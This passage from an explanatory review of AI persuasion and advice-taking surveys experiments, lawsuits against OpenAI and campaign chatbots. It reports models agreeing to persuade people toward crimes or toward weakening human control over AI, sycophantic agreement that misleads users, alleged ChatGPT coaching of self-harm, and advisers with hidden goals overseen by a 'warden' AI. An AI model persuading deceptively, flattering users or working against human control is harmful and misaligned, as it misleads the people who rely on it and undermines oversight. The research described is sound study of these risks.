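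Costello and colleagues also tested whether the damage could be reversed. After the first experiment, they told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims from the first. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, one participant's belief that the government controls behaviour with aircraft trails rose from 49 to 99 during the first conversation and fell to 10 after the correction.

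This is the most direct test of informed reversal in these studies, because participants learned the facts and changed their minds. The test is imperfect because the correction also came from a persuasive AI. The correction was also immediate, and the researchers knew exactly which claims were false. Someone misled by a chatbot at home will rarely get such a correction, and may already have spent money or refused a treatment by the time one arrives. The study did not measure such losses or ask about regret.

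### Will a model argue for anything?

Costello and colleagues had to ask the models to mislead people, so a model that refused would have been harmless in that setting. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested how often models refuse. In their test, developed at the research organisation FAR.AI, a model is asked to persuade a simulated user of one of 600 statements, from harmless opinions about cake to incitement to serious crimes, and a separate AI judges whether it tried. Because the users are simulated, the test can't show harm by any of the three standards.

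Willingness is still worth measuring, because testing whether persuasion succeeds on the worst topics would be unethical, and successes would be hard to detect. Suppose a terrorist group's chatbot won over one in 100,000 people it talked to. A million conversations would produce about ten recruits, but an experiment with 10,000 volunteers would have a 90 percent chance of finding none.

In tests, models that always refused direct requests for help with a crime often agreed to persuade someone else to commit it. Even the cautious Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade in around 30 percent of cases on the most harmful topics, according to a summary of the results, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025). GPT-4o refused 10 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the topic, but hardly ever after the researchers retrained it on harmful examples.

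*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a February 2026 update by Kowal, Timm and colleagues, found both progress and a setback. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for extreme harm, but Gemini 3 Pro did so in about 90 percent of cases, up from 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Setting Gemini 3 Pro to reason for longer cut the figure to about 25 percent. The results for OpenAI and Anthropic show that developers can prevent nearly all such attempts, at least when nobody has tampered with the model.

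Models that refuse requests on extreme topics still accept many other harmful ones. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 percent of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for weakening human control over AI. Much everyday harm would be even harder to screen out. A request to sell someone a stake in a property venture looks like ordinary sales work, and a model might have no way to detect that the venture was about to fail.

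### Agreement that misleads

A chatbot can also mislead people without being told to persuade them, through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If the retired teacher had already been keen on the property venture, a sycophantic chatbot could have ruined her just by agreeing that it was a wonderful idea.

Sycophancy does harm when people take agreement as evidence. Suppose a man thinks there is a 20 percent chance that his neighbours are spying on him. He asks a sensible friend, who would agree with him 90 percent of the time if it were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false. If the friend agrees, the odds rise ninefold, from 1:4 to 9:4, or a probability of 69 percent. If a second, equally sensible friend who judged independently also agreed, the probability would rise to 95 percent.

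Suppose a man thinks there is a 20 percent chance that his neighbours are spying on him. If a chatbot would agree with him whether or not they are, its agreement is not evidence, and he should stay at 20 percent. If he instead gives its agreement the weight he would give a sensible friend's, and asks it on two different days, he will reach 95 percent without having learned anything. Because he supplied the belief himself, a search for manipulative tactics or a hidden goal might find nothing.

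A company could produce such a chatbot without meaning to. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, participants found the AI more collaborative and its arguments stronger when it supported the theory than when it opposed it. The researchers suggest the AI seemed less adversarial because it affirmed something participants already found partly credible. A company that trained its models on ratings like these would reward agreement, even if it only wanted to please customers.

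Sycophancy fits the standard of informed reversal well, because the man would probably not have relied on the chatbot if he had known it would agree with anything. A standard based on regret would not detect the harm while he still held the belief.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They allege that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, coached people to harm themselves and helped some plan violent attacks. Florida had sued in June, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

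OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It concedes that no system can be perfect, but says it will keep adding safeguards and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stricter safeguards.

The alleged harms, which include death and serious injury, are far worse than any an experiment could risk. But a complaint is one side's account, and lawyers choose the cases that best support it. Complete chat records can show what ChatGPT wrote and whether its safeguards failed, but not what the person would have done without it.

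ChatGPT's large number of users makes this especially difficult. If one in every 10,000 of its 800 million weekly users would develop a delusion in a given year even without chatbots, that would be 80,000 people, and many of them would probably discuss the delusion with ChatGPT. Lawyers could then find hundreds of alarming conversations whether the chatbot had made thousands of people worse or none, so the number of such conversations is weak evidence about the cause.

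A company could get better evidence by releasing a less agreeable version of its AI to a random half of its users. If signs of delusion became rarer in that half than in the other, agreeableness would be the likely cause of the difference. OpenAI is much better placed than the states to make this comparison.

AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states' suits against OpenAI rely on consumer protection laws, and that the states also accuse the company of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety. A court could find that OpenAI misdescribed its product without deciding whether ChatGPT caused a particular death. Kanchwala's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* (2026) reports that the states want changes to the chatbot, civil penalties and damages.

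### Rules on manipulation

European rules also depend largely on harm. Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulation only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Under this approach, an AI that invented evidence to mislead a quiz taker would probably be lawful if the person lost only 70 pence.

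Waiting for significant harm leaves harmless advertising and clumsy sales talk alone, but a regulator may then find it hard, as the states do, to prove what a chatbot caused. The word "likely" helps because it could let the regulator act on evidence of risk before anyone is hurt. Experiments could supply some of that evidence, but someone would still have to argue that people who lose a pound in an experiment could lose their savings outside it.

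Companies can set stricter rules for themselves, and several now mention manipulation or related risks in the documents they publish about their models. Akbulut and colleagues list Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI among them, but add that standards for measuring manipulation are still at an early stage. Google has gone further and tested for manipulation under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its most advanced models.

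Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people more often than earlier models did, but it found no evidence that the model was more successful. Kowal and colleagues consider this too reassuring. On one measure, the odds that people changed sides had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the study had too few participants to rule out chance. They think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive. A test that small could easily miss a large increase in risk, so a company that relies on one should also report how large an increase the test could have detected.

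## Does persuasion in experiments carry over to ordinary life?

In November 2026, Tadepalli looked for evidence that campaigns and governments were changing minds with AI and found almost none. If AI persuades people as easily as these experiments suggest, such evidence should exist by now. Tadepalli's explanation is that laboratories test "easy-mode persuasion" on volunteers who have agreed to listen and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Outside the laboratory, people can delete a message without reading it.

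The argument covers only politics and social media, so it has little bearing on a chatbot that advises someone about their savings. The evidence is also uneven, and some of it concerns a kind of persuasion that the experiments didn't measure.

### Advertisements made with AI

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the US midterm elections of November 2026, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Tadepalli points out that Republicans did about 90 percent of this spending and lost badly. Deck gives 90 percent as the Republican share of the ads, not of the money, but by either measure the party that used AI more did worse.

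Total campaign ad spending had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026), so AI ads made up less than 3 percent of it. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because the project's count of AI ads, which relies on news stories, disclaimers and the researchers' own viewing, is too low, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026).

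We can learn little about conversational AI from these ads, because an AI-made ad is still a short video that can't answer a viewer's objections. Disclaimers may also have put some viewers off. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study by a political consultants' foundation in which voters distrusted videos more when they carried an AI disclaimer. But distrust doesn't always make a message less persuasive, and Gallegos and colleagues found that labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the written messages they tested were.

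### What an election result can show

Tadepalli considers the polls the most compelling evidence. If AI had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than their polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

An effect of a plausible size would have been too small to see in those results. Suppose $100 million of ordinary advertising moves the vote by 0.05 points towards the side that pays for it, and AI-made ads work twice as well. The $187 million would then have moved the vote by about 0.19 points, and the polling error was more than 20 times as large. Comparing the polls with the results would also have missed any voters whom AI persuaded early, because they would already have told pollsters their new preference.

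A Republican victory would have been equally weak evidence that AI works, because nobody knows how the election would have gone without AI, and voters had many other reasons for their choices. The result does rule out an enormous effect, such as a ten-point swing to whichever party bought the most AI ads.

### Covert propaganda

Foreign propagandists, who have fewer scruples than political campaigns, have also used ChatGPT. OpenAI began publishing reports on their operations in 2024. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads, so none had attracted much of a real audience. Some operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

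This is good evidence that fluent text alone doesn't attract an audience. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, since a post that nobody reads can't persuade anyone. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and those five used models that are now more than two years old. An operation that wrote privately to a dozen officials and convinced half of them would also score low on the scale.

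### Ten points times 1.7 percent

Campaign chatbots are much closer to the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes bots that hold thousands of text conversations a day using material the campaign has approved. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

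Other campaigns had similar trouble. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 1 percent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at a texting firm puts the usual reply rate at 5 to 10 percent, but also says that 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. Both figures could be right if the firm texts each person several times.

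A chatbot campaign's average effect on the people it targets is its effect on those who converse with the chatbot multiplied by the share who do. If a conversation moves people 10 points on the 0–100 scale and 1.7 percent reply, the average effect is 0.17 points. The political ads that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested moved candidate ratings by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.25 points out of 100. An ad that every voter watched would therefore have about seven times the chatbot's average effect, although it moves each viewer an eighth as much as a conversation does. The ad would match the chatbot's average effect if 14 percent of voters watched it.

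Even this comparison overstates the chatbot's effect, because the 10 points come from experiments on policy issues. Using the 2 to 3 points measured in the 2024 presidential race would reduce the average to between 0.03 and 0.05 points. The people who reply may also differ from those who don't, and if most of them already support the candidate, the chatbot can change few minds.

### Attention and settled views

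Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He says the bottlenecks are getting people's attention and changing the minds of those who already hold a view. He expects these to limit AI's influence, both helpful and harmful, for the foreseeable future. For example, a health service that wanted a chatbot to persuade people to quit smoking would also need to get smokers to reply to it.

The evidence for the second bottleneck is mixed. Chatbots changed support for Trump and Harris only slightly, but in several experiments the people who disagreed at the start changed their views the most. They had more room to move, and they had probably thought very little about many of the issues, so they may not have been attached to their initial views.

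Simon also reports an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people. By their figures, AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters with AI, or 10,000 without it. That would be enough to decide a close race, but the saving is modest given that AI writes almost for free.

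Estimates like these depend heavily on how often a conversation changes a vote. Suppose a text costs 3 cents and 1.7 percent of people answer. Starting one conversation then costs about $1.76. The cost per persuaded voter is about $35 if one conversation in 20 changes a vote, and about $88 if one in 50 does. Cheaper AI would hardly affect either figure, because most of the money goes to texts that nobody answers.

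### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

The best evidence against Tadepalli comes from people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Researchers at the University of Zurich used OpenAI's GPT-4o to run anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Linch, the accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98 percent of the forum's real users. OpenAI had earlier placed the same model at only about the 78th percentile, based on contractors' ratings of its written arguments.

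The accounts used false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The people they argued with had not consented to the study and had no way of knowing that an AI was inventing personal experiences to influence them. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

Linch agrees that the experiment was unethical but considers it more realistic for that reason, since anyone using AI to deceive the public would lie too. The experiment also shows that an AI's advantage can persist outside a paid study. But the forum's users had asked strangers to change their minds, so the AI already had their attention and met unusually little resistance. A percentile also only ranks an account against other users, so if most comments on the forum persuade nobody, an account could outrank nearly all users and still fail in most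 of its arguments. And because the accounts invented personal histories, the result can't show how well GPT-4o would have persuaded people without lying.

### Conversations people start themselves

People who consult a chatbot on their own initiative are already paying attention to it, so its average effect could be larger. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) cites a poll in which 15 percent of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. If those conversations moved people by 10 points in one direction, the average effect across all voters would be 1.5 points, nearly nine times that of the text campaign. Another 62 percent planned to use Google, which now puts AI-written summaries above its search results.

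People may currently use chatbots for politics less than the poll suggests. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate of 650,000 political questions a week. If Americans asked all of them, that would be about one question a week for every 400 adults. A firm aligned with the Democrats commissioned this research, and Higher Ground Labs also works on campaign technology, so both have some interest in making chatbots look important to campaigns.

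An even-handed assistant would push some users one way and some the other, so its average effect might be close to zero. Reaching the 1.5 points would require the same slant in millions of conversations. No campaign can arrange that by sending texts, but a company that controls a popular assistant could, and so could the assistant itself if it had its own aims. The midterms did not test this possibility or private decisions such as the teacher's.

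### Between the median person and the median professional

Linch gave an overall assessment of AI persuasion in October 2026 for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Linch rated current AI as somewhere between the median person and the median professional, such as a salesperson or a diplomat in a negotiation. The next levels up are the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion, and then superhuman persuasion.

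The ranking is lower than the experiments suggest partly because Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention, swaying crowds and founding ideologies. An AI that wins typed debates may be mediocre at most of these. Linch also considers the experiments contrived and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects. However, ethical rules prevent experimenters from bringing out everything a model can do, and published studies lag behind the newest models.

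Linch is only moderately confident in this ranking, and its reliance on real-world effects is questionable. A lack of visible effects could mean that AI is a weak persuader, or that few people have seriously used it to persuade people yet. Campaigns had hardly any experience with it before 2026. The average across many skills is also a poor guide to danger, because a fraudster needs to be good at only one of them.

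### A second AI as a guard

People who do give an AI their attention might have another AI watch the conversation for them. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people. Each participant made four decisions with an AI adviser: which candidate to hire, which business strategy to present to a board, where to invest, and how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. In half of the conditions, a second AI, the "warden", read the conversation and could send the participant private warnings, but could not block anything.

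Participants made the choice the dishonest adviser wanted 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one, even though the warden was an older and weaker model than the adviser. The warden helped most with investments, where the figure fell by 45 percentage points, and least with hiring, where the 19-point fall was not statistically significant. In simulations that replaced the human listeners with AIs, even wardens much less capable than the dishonest adviser offered some protection. This matters because people may one day need protection from a system more capable than any they trust.

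The warden also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the investment task, it sometimes treated sound advice about average returns as a possible trick. Suppose the warden prevents 35 bad decisions per 100 conversations with dishonest advisers and causes 8.6 per 100 with honest ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, it does more good than harm only when more than about one adviser in five is dishonest. If being manipulated is 50 times as harmful as rejecting good advice, as it might be for the teacher, the threshold falls to about one in 200. For the ministers deciding whether to close the airports, rejecting good advice could be the more harmful mistake, and an overly suspicious warden might persuade them to ignore a correct warning.

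The participants were 30 years old on average and were used to online studies. The adviser never saw the warden's messages, so it could not learn to evade them. A warden that reads only the conversation could detect that the chatbot was pressing the teacher to hurry, but it would need outside records to find the founder's bankruptcies.

### A test in the field

If a campaign tried to measure AI's influence by texting a random half of its list and surveying everyone later, the effect would be too diluted to detect. Assuming answers on the 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers would need about 490,000 survey answers from each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.17 points.

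Researchers could instead randomly assign people only after they reply to the first text, half to a persuasive AI and half to an AI that chats about something neutral. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 140 people in each group, and detecting a 2-point effect would take about 3,500. The Wisconsin campaign had more than 10,000 replies, so such a test is feasible if enough people answer a survey some weeks later. Adding a third group that texts with human volunteers would show whether AI is still more persuasive than people in this setting. Multiplying the persuasive AI's effect by the reply rate would then give the campaign's average effect on everyone it texted.

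Testing everyday assistants would require the cooperation of the companies that run them. Volunteers could agree that for six months their assistant might favour one side of certain low-stakes questions, without knowing which questions or which side. Researchers would survey their views separately and compare them with those of volunteers whose assistant stayed neutral. If the opinions of people who reply to an ordinary text, or who talk to an assistant every day, move as far as they do in the laboratory, the main limit on AI persuasion is getting people's attention. If they move much less, the laboratory figures are too high even for people who are paying attention.

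## Do ordinary people follow advice from machines?

People who ask a chatbot for advice are already paying attention to it, but it is less clear whether they act on the answer or benefit from doing so. Liking advice, following it and benefiting from it are separate outcomes, so a study that measures only one of them doesn't settle the other two.

### How far people move

Psychologists usually study advice by asking a person to estimate something, showing them an adviser's estimate and letting them revise. They then calculate the weight of advice:

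weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

For example, suppose a shopper guesses that a crate holds 40 apples, an adviser says 80, and the shopper settles on 52. The two first estimates were 40 apart and the shopper raised the guess by 12, so the weight of advice is 12 ÷ 40 = 0.3. It would be 0 if the shopper had ignored the adviser and 1 if the shopper had adopted the adviser's figure.

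A weight of 0.3 can be too low or too high. If the crate holds 80 apples, the shopper should have moved much further, and if it holds 42, the shopper moved too far. The best weight on average depends on how accurate the two people are. Suppose their errors are unrelated, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and each has an average squared error of 100. If the shopper gives the advice a weight of w, the average squared error of the final estimate is 100(1 − w)² + 100w². That comes to 100 if the shopper ignores the advice, 58 at a weight of 0.3 and 50 at a weight of 0.5, which is the lowest possible. If the adviser's average squared error is 400 instead, the best weight is 0.2, and a weight of 0.5 gives an error of 125, which is worse than ignoring the advice.

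People usually move less than halfway from their own initial estimate toward an adviser's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which combined 129 sets of data on 17,296 people, found an average weight of 0.37 when the adviser's description gave no hint of quality. Apparent quality had a modest effect, with an average of 0.32 for advisers who sounded poor and 0.48 for those who sounded good.

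### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people resist machine advice. In its first study, 361 people played a university admissions officer and used real application data to predict how well past business students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

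The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, another made 15 predictions and saw how they had done, a third did both, and the last did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for predicting the results of ten more students would depend on their own predictions or the model's. Each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1.

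Choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Their confidence in the model fell, but seeing their own larger mistakes did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

Neither the model nor the participants predicted the students' results well. In the practice round, the model missed by 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. If the students' results were evenly spread, someone who answered "50" every time would have missed by an average of 25. People who saw these errors had reason to distrust both sets of predictions, but their own more than the model's.

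The model did much better in another task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. It missed by about 4 places on average, and participants missed by about 8. Some of the 1,036 participants thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Of these, 63 percent chose it if they hadn't seen its forecasts and 55 percent if they had.

Unrealistic expectations may explain part of the reaction. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. They also overestimated themselves, expecting 17 exact answers when people averaged about 2.

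### The same advice with a different label

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found instead that people relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same estimate, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Some participants read that the estimate was the average guess of people in an earlier study, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. On average, participants moved their own guesses 30% of the way toward the estimate when it was attributed to people and 45% when it was attributed to the algorithm.

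Participants also gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm when they predicted the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive and funny a stranger would find a possible date (0.38 against 0.26). The researchers asked 119 academics to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a later experiment, participants knew that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates and the human advice on only one person's. They gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24. If people's errors were unrelated, the best weight for an average of 314 equally good guesses would be above 0.99.

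### What reconciles the two results

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues tested people who hadn't seen the algorithm make any mistakes. In the earlier study, people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts were not averse to it either.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and let people choose which estimate would determine their bonus. 88 percent chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, while 66 percent chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore confidence in one's own judgment, which would also lead people to ignore a human adviser.

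Expertise can make people more confident in their own judgment. Logg and colleagues put forecasting questions to 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's, their final forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

The type of task also matters. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Jackson Lu of MIT and seven colleagues, combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment. If either condition failed, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as a task where people favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical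 diagnosis as ones where they resist it.

This fits the study of admissions forecasts, since seeing a model make mistakes makes it look less capable. The dating experiment fits less easily, because choosing a date seems very personal. Perhaps participants were willing to use an algorithm because the date was for someone else. The rule also depends on what people believe about AI, which can change. For example, a chatbot that remembers someone's illnesses and family quarrels may no longer seem impersonal.

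Letting people adjust a machine's answer also reduces their resistance to it. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a model that missed by about 80 bikes on average. People were more willing to use the model when they could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes. Showing them charts of how it reached its predictions had no significant effect. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions, so departing from a machine's advice isn't always a mistake. People who ask a chatbot for advice can adjust the answer as much as they like, which may be one reason they accept it.

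### Chatbots and pensions

A chatbot's financial advice can change how much risk people take without improving their choices. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 400 South Korean employees whose pension plans let them choose their own investments. The employees divided an imaginary pension fund among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. After making a first choice, each saw an AI's recommendation and could revise.

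The researchers had given two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same product information and asked each for a portfolio. GPT-4 Turbo recommended a risky portfolio concentrated in a few products, and GPT-4o recommended a more cautious and varied one. Each participant saw one of the two portfolios at random, without learning which model had produced it.

About 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. For example, if one recommendation put 80 percent of the fund into risky products and the other put 30 percent, two otherwise similar groups of workers would end up with risky shares about 18 percentage points apart. The 37 percent figure reflects both the roughly one-fifth of participants who changed nothing and the rest, who typically made about half of the suggested change.

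People who saw the risky recommendation took on more risk and had higher expected returns. The researchers detected no difference between the groups in the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's expected return above that of a safe investment, divided by its risk. Everyone received AI advice, so the experiment can't show whether either recommendation was better than none.

Adding a short explanation to the recommendation did not detectably change how closely people followed it, but a bad explanation may make people less likely to follow advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised AI, describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was poor.

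### When people consult two AIs

A worker might receive a forecast from an employer's AI and then ask a personal chatbot for a second opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, tested a similar situation in an online forecasting game with 69 participants. When people saw recommendations from both an employer's AI and a personal AI, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first judgment and about two-thirds to the two AIs combined, which is more than people usually give a single adviser.

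Liu and Sinchaisri also show mathematically that an adviser who expects people to consult another AI has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a resident expects 40 centimetres of flood water and her chatbot gives the same figure, while the city's system correctly predicts 60. If she weights the three estimates equally, she will prepare for about 47 centimetres. The system would have to predict 100 for her to prepare for 60. But a neighbour who also expected 40, didn't ask a chatbot and averaged that estimate with the city's would then prepare for 70. No single forecast would lead both of them to prepare for 60. If the system does predict 100, both will also see that it was wrong by 40 centimetres.

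### Liking the adviser

People sometimes rate AI advisers highly without acting any differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided without discussing it. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was an AI or a human.

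People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. The AI also used more words per conversation, 525 against 65. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences in donations was statistically significant.

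This is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem, because donations varied so much. The results are compatible with AI advice having lowered the average donation by about £10, a third of what people gave without advice, or having raised it by about £1.

The AI may also have had little effect because it recommended roughly what people were already inclined to do. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Someone who plans to give £30 and is advised to give £37 would give only £7 more by following the advice exactly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people would respond if an AI told them something they didn't want to hear.

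The AI approved of the participant's plan, openly or by implication, in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. Participants who received more agreement and reassurance tended to see their adviser as less manipulative, whether it was an AI or a human. Sycophancy may therefore explain some of the trust people report in AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues' fundraising AI did change donations, by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus. It was instructed to persuade people to give, while Maier and colleagues told theirs only that someone would ask for advice. The studies also differed in their stakes and models, but an adviser with its own goal is likely to change behaviour more than one that adapts to the user.

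### Ratings depend on the comparison

The human advisers in the donation experiment were ordinary participants with no special knowledge. AI does less well against professional advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 Americans personal finance advice with the same facts and recommendations written in different styles. People rated the financial-planner style above the AI style on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice. They also rated the AI-style text higher when it was labelled as an expert's than when it had no label. Nobody in the study had to make a financial decision.

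Whether people prefer human or AI advice may depend on whether they have to act on it. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a summary from the American Marketing Association, describes a meta-analysis which found that people liked human and AI advice about equally when they only had to judge it, but generally preferred a human adviser when they had to decide whether to accept it. This preference was weaker when the decision had little to do with their own lives. Studies that only collect ratings could therefore overestimate how readily people would follow an AI on a serious personal matter.

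People's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice can also fail to predict how much they follow it. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but neither preference affected how far the advice moved their forecasts. Participants responded mainly to how close the advice was to their own view and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

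### Following personal advice without feeling better

Many people report acting on a chatbot's advice about their own lives. In a 2025 study, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, had people talk to an AI for 20 minutes. *Tailored to you* reports that participants later said they had followed the AI's advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. But the advice did not improve their well-being, according to the title of the 2025 study, which Maier and colleagues cite.

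Such reports are weaker evidence than observed choices, because people may exaggerate how much they did or credit the AI with things they had already planned. Advice can also be sound without making anyone noticeably happier. Someone who follows a chatbot's suggestion to have a mole checked may feel no different afterwards, even if the visit saves their life. Still, the result means that a company can't treat the number of people who follow its chatbot's advice as proof that the chatbot helps them.

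### A chatbot that is always wrong

People may keep following a bad adviser if they never learn how its advice turned out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. In the first four discussions, an AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

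When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they followed the reliable AI 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without this feedback, the AI that had always been right persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 percent, so they did not learn to prefer the reliable adviser.

People over-relied on the AI in that they tended to trust it from the start and lost trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In the final experiment, which gave feedback, they followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent. A good record also increased trust in AI more than it increased trust in humans. Dietvorst and colleagues were therefore right that people turn away from a machine when they see it make mistakes, but mistakes that people don't see don't have this effect.

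The quiz takers in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment became harder to fool even though nobody told them the right answers until the end. Their questions may have been easier to check against what they already knew. Working alone, they got 70 percent of two-option questions right. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 40 percent of the answers, enough to give a person a 92 percent chance of catching a consistently wrong adviser at least once in five questions. Jones and colleagues chose harder questions. Students who tried them out beforehand got only 47 percent right, so someone who judged a perfect adviser against their own answers would have thought it wrong more than half the time.

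Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion in these experiments. People whose questionnaire answers showed that they enjoy thinking hard were the best at resisting. The first experiment used only 123 psychology students, and five short conversations are very different from years of using the same assistant.

Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that people both underuse good AI and rely too much on bad AI. Feedback could help with both problems, but people get it much sooner for some kinds of advice than for others. The retired teacher could learn within an hour whether her chatbot's recipe worked, and within a day whether its weather forecast was right. She might not learn for years whether its advice about the property venture was right, and by then she would have formed her opinion of the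 chatbot from its recipes and forecasts.

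## Do professionals and officials follow machine advice when the stakes are high?

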